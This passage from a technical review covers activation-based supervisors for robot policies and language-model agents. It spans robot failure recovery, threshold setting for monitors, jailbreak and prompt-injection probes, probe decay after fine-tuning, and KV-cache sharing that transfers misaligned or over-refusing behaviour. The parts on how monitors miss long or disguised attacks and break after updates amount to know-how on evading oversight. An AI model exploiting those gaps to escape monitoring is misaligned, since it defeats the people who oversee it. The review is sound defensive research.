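| Intervention | Reverse recent movements, then retry | Push back, then avoid the failed spot | Pause, then nudge the arm or camera |
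| What selects it | Fixed rule | Fixed rule | Mostly fixed rules for each failure type |
| Success without and with it | 61.0% and 68.4% for the weakest of three policies | 69.6% and 74.1% | Not measured |
| Physical robot | No | No | Yes, for detection and for example corrections |

### Backtrack: retreat and try again

VLAs learn mostly from successful demonstrations, which contain few examples of how to continue after a mistake. Landeg and Tambe propose returning the arm to a more familiar position and letting the unchanged policy try again.

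A small network reads the activations that the policy's vision-language model produces from the camera images and instruction, and estimates the probability that the run will fail. Landeg and Tambe trained it on 8,000 to 20,000 runs per policy, labelled only as successes or failures. When the probability exceeds a threshold between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on the policy, the system pauses the policy and replays the arm's recent movements in reverse. It either reverses 50 steps or keeps reversing until the estimated risk has fallen, then returns control to the policy. It can do this up to three times per run. The reversal reopens the gripper if it passes the moment of a grasp, but it doesn't put displaced objects back.

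On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated multi-stage tasks, success rose from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA, from 85.3% to 92.4% for $\pi_0$-FAST and from 94.7% to 96.3% for $\pi_{0.5}$. Each comparison used 2,500 runs per condition, and the confidence intervals for all three gains exclude zero. Landeg and Tambe used some of these runs to choose the settings. On the remaining runs, the gains were 7.2, 7.4 and 0.7 points, so the result for $\pi_{0.5}$ is the least certain.

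Extra time doesn't explain the improvement, because the assisted and unassisted robots had the same step limit and retreating used up steps. On the shorter LIBERO tasks, where the policies already succeeded 85–99% of the time, most differences were close to zero. Retreats can also interrupt runs that would have succeeded. With a low threshold and long retreats, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate fell by 1.9 points.

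This is good evidence that retreating and retrying helps in simulation, but weaker evidence that reading internal state helps, because Landeg and Tambe did not compare Backtrack with a retreat triggered by other signals, such as the arm no longer making progress or an outside camera showing a fallen object.

They also trained a version of the network for $\pi_{0.5}$ on the embeddings that *enter* the vision-language model, which encode the camera images and instruction before that model has processed them together. On recorded runs, it predicted failure about as well as the version trained on the model's output (AUROC 0.980 versus 0.977). The warning may therefore come mainly from what the scene looks like, which an outside observer, such as a separate image classifier, could also detect.

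The same applies to MetaWorld, a second simulated benchmark, where Landeg and Tambe used only the embeddings. All 12 settings they tried raised SmolVLA's success rate from 72.3%, by 2.4 to 5.2 percentage points. Backtrack still saves computation by reusing numbers the policy has already produced, and its network adds less than 1% to the policy's parameters.

### ProbeAct: using positions that the policy fails to act on

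ProbeAct's probe reads layer 8 of OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, and estimates where the relevant objects are in three dimensions. The probe doesn't predict failure, so fixed rules detect it by comparing these positions with the arm's movement. A grasp has failed if the gripper closes completely, which means it caught nothing, or if the arm rises afterward but the object stays where it was. Another rule detects objects that the robot drops on the way.

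After a first failure, the system pushes the arm back and lets the policy try again. If the policy fails again in the same area, the system places an imaginary sphere around that spot. Let $c$ be the centre of the sphere, $r$ its radius and $x$ the position of the gripper. The system computes

$$h(x) = \lVert x-c \rVert^2 - r^2,$$

which is positive outside the sphere and zero on its surface. Before each movement $u$, it requires

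$$\nabla h(x) \cdot u \ge -\gamma\, h(x),$$

where $\gamma$ controls how quickly the gripper may approach. Engineers call this a *control barrier function*. If the policy's movement satisfies the condition, the system leaves it alone, and otherwise it makes the smallest change that does.

For a sphere of radius 5 cm, a gripper 10 cm from its centre, and $\gamma = 1$, the value of $h$ is $100 - 25 = 75$. If the policy outputs a movement of 5 cm straight towards the centre, the left side of the condition is $2 \times 10 \times (-5) = -100$, which is below $-75$. The system shortens the movement to 3.75 cm, where the left side is exactly $-75$. The limit tightens as the gripper gets closer, so the arm slows down before it reaches the place where it failed.

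Zhang and colleagues tested ProbeAct on LIBERO-plus, which changes the lighting, camera angle, object layout and other conditions of the LIBERO tasks. The total success rate rose from 69.6% to 74.1%. The largest gain, from 31.9% to 40.3%, came when the robot started in an unusual position. With a changed background, the success rate rose only from 93.3% to 93.5%. ProbeAct also helped a version of the policy that the LIBERO-plus team had fine-tuned on these kinds of changes. When the robot started in an unusual position, that version's average success rate rose from 28.0% to 32.2%.

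Zhang and colleagues have more direct evidence than Landeg and Tambe that the policy's activations contain information it fails to use. In 300 runs with changed layouts, they compared the probe's estimate of the target's position with where the gripper first closed. In failed runs, the gripper missed the target by 35 cm on average, while the probe was off by only 10 to 12 cm. The policy's middle layers often represented the object's location fairly well even as the policy reached for the wrong place. Jiao and Anderson's guard models had a similar gap between the information in their activations and their verdicts.

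It is still unclear how much of the recovery depends on the probe. A fully closed gripper reveals an empty grasp without access to activations, and a separate vision model could also locate the objects. Zhang and colleagues don't compare ProbeAct with a version that uses such a model. They also trained the probe on exact object positions from the simulator, which would have to be measured some other way on a physical robot.

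It is also unclear how many tasks failed because of ProbeAct. A breakdown of 2,591 tasks lists 1,643 that succeeded with and without ProbeAct, 151 that it rescued and 724 that failed either way. The remaining 73 are unexplained, and some of these may be tasks that the policy would have completed without ProbeAct.

### VLA-TuG: matching the correction to the failure

Podolinsky and colleagues argue that a robot should respond differently to a missed grasp and a wrong destination. Their system, VLA-TuG, reads activations from middle or late layers of two policies, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T-N1.7. An LSTM tracks these activations over time and outputs a failure score, along with a probability for each of ten failure types, such as picking the wrong object, dropping something or getting stuck.

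SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including those after the mistake, whereas VLA-TuG trains only on the steps up to the mistake. A language model marked the point in each recording where the failure became apparent. Excluding the later steps should favour signals that come before a failure, and it helped most when the new task required a skill missing from training.

Podolinsky and colleagues measured the share of failures each detector caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. On tasks with a new skill, VLA-TuG scored 39.0% and the LSTM version of SAFE scored 30.1%. On new combinations of familiar skills and objects, they scored 47.0% and 41.2%, and on the mildest change of task they were about equal. On new tasks with a physical Kinova arm, they scored 25.8% and 25.1%, compared with roughly 20% or less for random alarms.

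VLA-TuG also sets its threshold to limit both false alarms and failures that it doesn't catch in time. It accepts a threshold only if the calibration runs support both limits with 90% confidence, and otherwise reports that it can't meet them. When the limits were set at no more than 20% false alarms and at least 35% of failures caught in time, it found a threshold in 7 of 14 simulated test setups. On unseen tasks, it met the false-alarm limit in 5 of those 7 setups and caught enough failures in time in 4.

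Predicting the failure type is harder. In simulated tests on unseen tasks, VLA-TuG's first guess was right 20% to 26% of the time, averaged equally across seven groups of failures, compared with 14% for random guessing. On new tasks with the physical robot, the same kind of average was 22% across five groups, compared with 20% for random guessing. A planner that relied on the first guess would usually choose a correction for the wrong problem.

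Podolinsky and colleagues suggest considering the three most likely failure types and preparing for the riskiest. In simulation, the true type was among the three in 56% to 60% of failures on unseen tasks, compared with 43% for random guesses. That accuracy might be enough to decide whether to stop the robot or let it retry, but not to choose a precise movement.

The corrections are only demonstrations. In one simulated example, the robot is about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a drainer. The system pauses the policy and nudges the gripper towards the correct side, and the policy then completes the task. In a physical example, a nudge towards a mushroom turns a missed grasp into a successful one. According to the abstract, this kind of steering improves task success, but Podolinsky and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the steering. They do not compare success rates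 with and without the corrections, so VLA-TuG provides evidence about detection but not about recovery.

Its design would let a learned planner, such as a vision-language model, receive the alarm and the predicted failure type and then choose a recovery tool. In the simulated demonstrations, though, the corrections came from fixed heuristics for each failure type. ProbeAct also uses a fixed rule to divide instructions into subtasks, looking for words such as "both" and "and". The measured gains in these three papers therefore come from simple movements that engineers specified in advance. To show that a planner benefits from reading activations, researchers would need to compare how many tasks the robot completes when one planner receives the policy's activations and another receives only the camera images, with the same recovery movements available to both.

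## When is an internal signal reliable enough to trigger an intervention?

Rogers and colleagues' robot failure detector had an AUROC of 0.81, but at its most sensitive setting it would have interrupted 64% of successful runs. About half of the runs in that experiment failed. Unsafe actions by a deployed language-model agent should be much rarer, so false alarms matter even more.

### Rare events and false alarms

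Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 tasks, of which 1% are unsafe. Its supervisor detects 70% of unsafe tasks and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches 70 of the 100 unsafe tasks, but it also raises false alarms on 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 70 of its 565 alarms, or about 12%, are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of tasks is unsafe, the detection rate is $D$ and the false-alarm rate is $F$, the share of alarms that are right is

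$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

In this example, catching all 100 unsafe tasks would raise the share to only 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 59%.

AUROC gives little information about whether a signal is reliable enough to trigger an intervention, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would use. If every unsafe task gets the same score, higher than the scores of 94% of safe tasks and lower than the rest, the AUROC is 0.94. A threshold that flags 5% of safe tasks lies above that score and catches no unsafe tasks, while one that flags 7% catches them all.

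*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use internal signals. The tests covered four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On Llama-2, one detector reached an AUROC of 0.942 for one of the families. It caught 11.4% of those prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at a rate of 7.6%. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, none of the detectors caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average across the families, although average AUROCs reached 0.962.

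Probes that detect mistakes in tool calls also raise many false alarms. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), probes set to catch 90% of the mistakes also flagged an average of about 34% of correct calls for models with 70 billion parameters, and 50–60% for models with about 8 billion. Pausing an agent on a third of its correct calls would slow it down considerably.

### Repeated checks on the same task

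A supervisor usually checks an agent several times during a task, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. If each of $n$ independent checks has a false-alarm rate of $p$, the chance that a safe task triggers at least one alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.05$, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% for five checks, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. In the example above, ten checks per task would interrupt almost 4,000 of the 9,900 safe tasks.

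Real checks are rarely independent. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, ten checks interrupt 5% of safe tasks when the same tasks trigger every check, but 50% when different tasks trigger each one. As Gao points out, an operator therefore can't use the false-alarm rate per check alone to work out how many tasks the supervisor will interrupt. The simplest solution is to record each safe task's highest score across all its checks and set the threshold from those scores.

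### How many safe cases does it take to set a threshold?

Suppose an operator runs the detector on $m$ safe tasks and decides to raise an alarm only above the highest score among them. The operator wants at most a share $\alpha$ of future safe tasks to trigger an alarm. Let $t$ be the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all safe tasks exceed. The chosen threshold is too low only if all $m$ scores fall below $t$. Each one does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so for independent tasks the risk is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep this risk at or below $\delta$, the operator needs

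$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For a 5% false-alarm rate at 95% confidence, $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05. The formula gives 58.4, so the operator needs 59 safe tasks. A 10% rate requires 29 tasks, a 1% rate 299, and a 0.1% rate 2,995. Ruan and colleagues calculate their minimum number of successful test runs the same way.

With only 59 safe tasks, the operator has to set the threshold at the highest safe score, and few unsafe tasks might score above it. More data allow a lower threshold. With 100 safe tasks, the operator can use the second-highest score for a 5% false-alarm rate or the fifth-highest for a 10% rate. The tasks have to be independent, so ten runs of the same task count as one task.

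The examples used to set a threshold also have to resemble the tasks the agent will face in use. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from a curated dataset. On real users' prompts, a linear probe had false-alarm rates of 12% to 20%, depending on the model, above the roughly 9% that chance could explain. Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts instead brought false alarms close to or below 5%, but average detection fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. Much of the earlier detection had come from thresholds that were too low.

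Changing the detector's training examples can also shift its performance in ways an average doesn't show. When Tehabsim and colleagues gave one detector training examples of a jailbreak family it had almost always missed on Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

Using a probe on a model other than the one it was trained on is riskier still. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), doing so lowered the detection rate on one dataset from 82.0% to 55.4% at a 10% false-alarm rate, and AUROC understated the drop. Operators should therefore retest the threshold after any update to the executor.

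### Gao's audit

Gao checked whether monitors could meet these requirements in four settings, each with a text-only monitor, one that used activations and one that combined the two. Gao used separate safe cases to set thresholds for false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%, and required at least 80% detection at both rates. No monitor met that requirement in any setting.

The table gives the AUROC of the combined monitor, followed by detection rates for the text monitor and the combined monitor.

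| Setting | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detection at the 5% setting | Detection at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a prompt is high-stakes | 0.957 | 37.8% → 64.2% | 66.6% → 74.2% |
| LASR | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | 0.935 | 61.3% → 71.9% | 74.1% → 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey a prompt injection | 0.799 | 5.3% → 2.6% | 57.9% → 57.9% |
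| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

Activations helped with high-stakes prompts and refusals. On high-stakes prompts, the 26-point gain is over a weak baseline, a text monitor that used only word patterns. The 8-point gain at the 10% setting could be due to chance. The evidence from refusals is stronger because the text monitor for refusals also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter model that had read the same request. Some test requests had appeared in the training data, but on the 762 that had not, the gain at the 5% setting was still 8 points.

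Gao also used the refusal data to show that a monitor with a lower AUROC can make a better alarm. Training the activation monitor to separate cases at low false-alarm rates lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A version designed for the 5% setting reduced detection, so the result illustrates the point but doesn't establish a reliable training method.

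The AgentDojo results were much worse. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B reads a tool result that contains an injected instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. Gao ran each of the 82 cases ten times and scored the ten attempts together. A case counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags any attempt in which the agent behaved safely, and as a detection if it flags any unsafe attempt. Because 31 cases had both safe and unsafe attempts, the same case can count as both a false alarm and a detection.

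A secondary monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. Part of this gap arises because the AUROC compares individual attempts, whereas the threshold has to be above the highest score from up to ten safe attempts in nearly every case. This threshold suits a system that retries its tasks, but a system that runs each task once would need its own. When Gao repeated the analysis with one attempt per case, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting and the combined monitor caught 2.

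At the 10% setting, the main activation monitor, which read only the last token, raised false alarms on 18.7% of cases with a safe attempt. The combined monitor and the text monitor both did so on 20.0%, so the problem wasn't specific to activations. Gao had 100 cases for setting the thresholds, so a shortage of calibration data doesn't explain it either. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the activation monitor would have raised that many false alarms only about 0.2% of the time, so the test cases probably differed from the calibration cases in a way that increased false alarms.

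An overall false-alarm rate can also hide a higher rate on some tasks. At the 5% setting, both of the text monitor's false alarms were on tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging app. Its false-alarm rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

Gao had decided in advance that the AgentDojo test needed at least 40 cases with an unsafe attempt. It had 38, so Gao labels the result "support-insufficient". The secondary monitor detected none of the 38, which is compatible with a true detection rate of at most about 9%, so two more cases would hardly have improved its result. The test's scope is a more important limitation, because it covered one agent model, one type of attack and four groups of tasks. The alarms failed in that setting, but Gao doesn't claim that activation monitors fail in general.

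On ST-WebAgentBench, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao set no threshold because there were only 23 independent safe cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% false-alarm rate. Without a threshold, the monitor never raises an alarm, so it has no false alarms, but Gao rightly doesn't count this as a success.

### What developers report from production

Large developers have far more data for setting thresholds. For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. Their main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, which averaged about 900,000 tokens.

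A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a short attack in a long prompt. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score 4 each, every other token scores −0.5, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. In a 100-token prompt, the average is $(80 - 40)/100 = 0.4$, so the probe detects the attack. In a 10,000-token prompt with the same 20 harmful tokens, the average is $(80 - 4{,}990)/10{,}000 = -0.49$, so the probe misses it. In the Gemini tests, a linear probe of this kind missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of attacks in long ones.

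Using the highest token scores instead finds the attack, but any token can then cause a false alarm. One probe of this type missed no long attacks but raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.1% of short ones. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected combines the two approaches by taking a weighted average within each ten-token window and using the highest average. Without training on long prompts, it missed 3.0% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

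The selected probe was much weaker against deliberate evasion. It missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the same attacks. This is one reason to send doubtful cases to a larger model. One system that combined a probe with Flash in this way made fewer errors than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much to run.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout each exchange to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe score above a threshold triggers a second check, never a refusal by itself. A classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system then decides whether to refuse using a weighted average of the two scores.

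Checking at every token could produce many false alarms, because a single odd token might stop a harmless response. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, and they smooth its scores with a moving average during use. On recorded jailbreaks, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, partly because their errors overlapped less than those of two text classifiers.

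In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in a shadow deployment, which measures what a system would do on real traffic before it takes control. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Had the probe made the final decision at the same threshold, it would have refused everything it escalated. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the probe in a two-stage system can raise more false alarms because they lead to another check instead of a refusal.

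That post describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. They don't report how many of those refusals were correct, so the figure shows that the system rarely interrupts users, but not what share of its alarms are right.

A second stage would also help in the example of 10,000 tasks. Suppose the probe's 565 alarms go to a larger model that confirms 90% of the unsafe cases and wrongly confirms 2% of the safe ones. The system then raises 63 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so 86% of its alarms are right instead of 12%. However, the larger model never sees the 30 unsafe tasks that the probe missed. The operator should therefore set the probe's threshold low enough to catch most of them, as far as its budget for extra checks allows.

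The two developers send different cases to the larger model. The Gemini system sends only cases with middling scores, and *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* also describes sending the most uncertain cases to a language model. Checking only these cases saves computation, but a mistaken high score from the probe leads straight to an intervention. Anthropic's system sends every high-scoring case to the second stage, which seems safer when an intervention has serious consequences.

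Both production systems look for harmful requests or responses in users' conversations. Kramár and colleagues tested only prompts and didn't study whether to flag a model partway through a task. Their results and Anthropic's are good evidence for using probes as a low-compute first filter against misuse, but much weaker evidence for stopping an agent because a probe predicts that its next action will be unsafe.

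### When does intervening help?

Even a correct alarm can make things worse if the agent handles the interruption badly. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict from an agent's text whether the agent would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

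On HotPotQA, these interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 38.5%. They lowered GLM-4.7's by at most about four points. The critic read text, but the same calculation applies to a probe. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent fails without intervention, $r$ the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

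$$p\,r-(1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$.

In a trial on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household environment, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time. The interventions turned about 12% of failures into successes and about 56% of successes into failures. They should therefore raise the success rate by $0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56$, or about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. If Qwen3-8B had failed only half its tasks, interventions with the same effects would have lowered the success rate by 22 percentage points.

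Vasudev and colleagues recommend a 50-task trial of this kind before deployment. It takes little effort and can prevent a large loss, but its estimates can be rough. Because 89% of tasks failed, each run contained only five or six successes from which to estimate $d$. The calculation also counts all failures equally, whereas an operator might accept several ruined tasks to prevent one irreversible payment to a fraudster.

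### What to decide before deployment

Before looking at any test results, an operator has to fix five things. The example is an agent that pays invoices.

| Choice | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The agent is about to make a payment that the user has not authorized | A probe that detects an injected instruction does not necessarily predict whether the agent will obey it |
| Timing | After the agent writes the payment call and before the software runs it | A later alarm cannot prevent the payment, while an earlier one may come before the agent has settled on an action |
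| Unit | One invoice, including all checks and retries | A false-alarm rate per check understates how many invoices the supervisor will delay |
| Threshold | At most 1% of safe invoices trigger an alarm, based on at least 299 independent safe invoices from normal use | Curated examples may give a threshold that is too low for real invoices |
| Response | Hold the payment, ask a larger model to check it, and send confirmed alarms to a person | A short hold costs much less than cancelling a valid payment |

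These choices depend on one another. If the agent starts retrying failed payments, for example, each invoice has more chances to trigger a false alarm, so the operator needs to set a new threshold. A better probe needs a new threshold too. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, raised probes' AUC by up to about four points by adding a short classification instruction after the user's message and reading the activations there. They stress that this improves the ranking but does not recalibrate the scores.

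## How do errors pass from one model to the other?

Connecting two models lets a mistake in one affect the other, even without an attack. A supervisor can interrupt an agent that was doing well, and a latent channel can add a misleading state to a computation that would otherwise have been correct. Errors pass between models by five main routes, and researchers have tested remedies for only some of them.

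### The supervisor misreads a sound state

Suppose an agent is summarizing a company's security handbook, which quotes an example of a prompt injection. The agent correctly treats the example as a quotation, but a probe trained to detect injections flags it, and the system stops the agent. The agent's task fails solely because of the probe's error. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders had a similar problem with conversations about designing evaluations.

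A high AUROC doesn't rule out such mistakes. Gao cites a study of computer-use agents by Li, Fan and Zhuang as evidence that even a probe with an AUC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content.

The remedy is to set the threshold using safe cases from normal use. When Tehabsim and colleagues did this, false alarms fell, but so did detection.

Recalibration also needs enough data. Gao repeated the AgentDojo analysis ten times, each time using a different one of the agent's ten attempts at each case and setting a new threshold. At the 10% setting, the combined monitor's detection rate ranged from 0% to 95.7%. The first run had only 14 unsafe test cases, so much of the variation could be chance. With a similar amount of data, an operator could easily get a threshold that looks excellent or useless just by luck.

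### The executor changes and the supervisor does not

Developers often update a model after training a probe on it. They may *quantize* it, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run, or fine-tune it for a new purpose. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantized model.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested whether old probes still work after such updates by training linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applying them unchanged to updated versions of those models. The probes covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the difference between unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them. Repeating the test across several layers and training samples gave 2,520 comparisons.

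| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all methods | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization alone did little damage to probes, but fine-tuning often made them much worse. Merging the adapter into the model's weights gave almost the same results as keeping it separate, so the damage came from the fine-tuning, not from how the software served the adapter.

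A probe can fail in this way even if the model still represents the property as clearly as before. The earlier probe has $w = (3, -1)$ and $b = -6$. Before the sigmoid, it gives the average evaluation prompt, at (4, 1), a score of 5 and the average real-user prompt, at (1, 2), a score of −5. If fine-tuning rotates all activations by 90 degrees, these averages move to (−1, 4) and (−2, 1). They are still the same distance apart, but the probe gives both a score of −13, so it can't distinguish them.

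Duan's results suggest that something like this happened, though with less extreme changes. In 42 cases, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The updated models still contained the information, but the old probes used the wrong direction to read it.

AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons for the personal information probe, but in only 8% for the probe that separates unsafe requests from safe lookalikes. The second probe's relative stability is surprising because safety training changes how the model handles exactly those requests.

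A small fall in AUC can also accompany a larger practical loss. For high-stakes situations, the median AUC fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases detected at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by almost 12 percentage points. This figure assumes that the operator adjusts the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate at 1%. If the operator keeps the old threshold, false alarms could rise as well.

Duan tested a cheap repair that needs no new labels. Both the old and the updated model process the same ordinary prompts, and software learns a map $A$ that turns each new activation $h'$ back into something close to the old activation $h$:

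$$A h' \approx h, \qquad s = \sigma(w \cdot A h' + b)$$

In the example above, $A$ would rotate the activations back by 90 degrees, and the probe's scores would return to 5 and −5. Of 216 comparisons in this test, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. Duan uses a lenient definition of "repaired", which requires recovering only half the lost AUC, but the typical recovery was much larger. The personal-information probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps learned from mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the two models.

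This is the best-tested remedy for any of the five routes, although the evidence covers only two fairly small models. An operator has to keep the old model, or at least its activations on the shared prompts, and should set a new threshold after the repair. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after every fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization. Duan also trained a program to predict which probes would deteriorate, which could help an operator with many probes decide what to check first. On a model it wasn't trained on, the program did little better than a table of past averages.

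### The supervisor and executor share a blind spot

Suppose an agent misunderstands a contract clause and pays the wrong supplier. If the supervisor is a copy of the same model, it may misunderstand the clause in the same way and approve the payment. A second reader helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two readers each miss 20% of unsafe actions, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%, but if they miss the same actions, the combined miss rate stays at 20%.

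In Khan and Khan's Cognitive Companion, Gemma 4 E4B was both the agent and the supervisor that labelled the probe's training data. Any loop or drift that Gemma missed would have entered the training data as normal progress. In the data collected for the six-task comparison, Gemma labelled only 3 of 32 steps as degraded. Nobody labelled the steps independently, so the low count could mean either that the agent was mostly doing well or that the supervisor was missing problems.

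Sharing weights doesn't always make a reader worse. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model as a critic to predict agents' failures, and it did so better for the Qwen-3-8B agent (AUROC 0.982) than for GLM-4.7 (0.966) or MiniMax-M2.1 (0.897). The agents differed in other ways, and a high average can hide a rare kind of failure that both Qwen models miss. Still, a supervisor may be good at recognizing the usual mistakes of a model from its own family. In Bersia and Gaintseva's work, oracles trained on the model with the secret were worst at finding it, which shows that overlap in training can matter more than overlap in architecture.

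The remedy is an independent reader. Anthropic's production system comes close to testing one, since its probe and text classifier shared fewer errors than two text classifiers did. This result supports using different kinds of readers, but it comes from jailbreaks in conversations, and both readers use Claude models. A direct test for agents would compare a supervisor that shares the executor's weights with a similarly capable one that doesn't.

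### Injected state disrupts a working computation

A second model's state can harm a receiver that performs well alone, as when the Bicameral Model's connection lowered accuracy on GSM8K. A shared KV cache is a less obvious way for this to happen. Liu, Huang and colleagues explain in *DroidSpeak* that companies often run several fine-tuned variants of a model for different tasks, and that these variants often process prompts with the same beginning. If one variant has already computed the cache for that beginning, the others can save time by reusing it, but they then continue from keys and values that a different model computed.

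In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) tested how such a swap affects behaviour. They fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, such as always answering in German, refusing harmless requests or converting sentences into a formal structure. They then had each original model generate answers from the fine-tuned model's cache, and vice versa, without changing the prompt text.

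Fine-tuned behaviors often transferred with the cache. An original model using a fine-tuned model's cache could start answering in German or refusing harmless requests, although its own weights had not changed. One version of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never gave misaligned answers with its own cache, but it did 4.8% of the time when the fine-tuned model supplied the cache for both the prompt and the answer. This setup requires both models to run throughout, so it goes further than ordinary reuse of a prompt's cache.

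The effect also works in the other direction. When a fine-tuned model used the original model's cache, it lost most of the habits and attitudes it had learned. This could suppress an unwanted behaviour, but it could also remove a safety behaviour the developer had added. *To Cache or Not to Cache* (Lin and colleagues, 2026), which Loos and Eberle cite, studies this loss of safety and how to mitigate it.

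Tests that measure only task accuracy may miss such a change. In Loos and Eberle's experiments, skills such as extracting data from text usually survived when the fine-tuned model reused the original's prompt cache, but its habits and attitudes mostly did not. Exceptions included the task of converting sentences into a formal structure, where 17–41% of answers turned into repetitive text when the original model supplied the whole cache.

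Compressing a cache can have a similarly hidden effect even without a second model. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou stored the caches of eleven models in fewer bits and tested whether the models still refused harmful requests. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only about 3%. Some models began to lose refusals at 6 bits and others only at 2, so no single setting is safe for all of them. The paper also describes a way to diagnose the problem with just 20 calibration prompts.

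The most reliable repair for a mismatched cache is for each model to process the whole prompt itself, but this loses the time that sharing saves. DroidSpeak keeps part of the saving by recomputing only selected layers (*Positions Are Not Facts*, 2026). *ICaRus* avoids the mismatch by freezing the part of the model that writes the cache and fine-tuning only the part that reads it, so all variants produce the same cache. The developers of these systems mainly want faster serving and often measure success as accuracy. For example, *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (2026) cites a method that translates caches between models of different sizes and kept 73–98% of accuracy on four of six pairs. A company that shares caches should therefore test refusals and other safety behaviour separately.

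For connections like the Bicameral Model's, another possible remedy is to limit how strongly one model can write into the other. With the mixing rule described earlier, the receiver's activation moves by

$$\lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{own}} \rVert = s\, \lVert f(h_{\text{sender}}) - h_{\text{own}} \rVert.$$

If the receiver's state is 2 and the translated state is 10, capping the gate $s$ at 0.1 limits the change in the receiver's state to 0.8. But a translated state of 100 would still change it by 9.8, so the system also needs to limit the size of the translated state.

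The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Loos and Eberle found that the effect generally grew as they replaced more of the cache, which suggests that smaller writes do less damage. But they varied how many tokens' entries they replaced, not how strongly they mixed the two caches. They also found that replacing the entries of a single token at the end of the prompt could greatly change attitudes such as misalignment. Limiting the number of tokens would therefore give little protection if the system still replaced the entries of an influential one.

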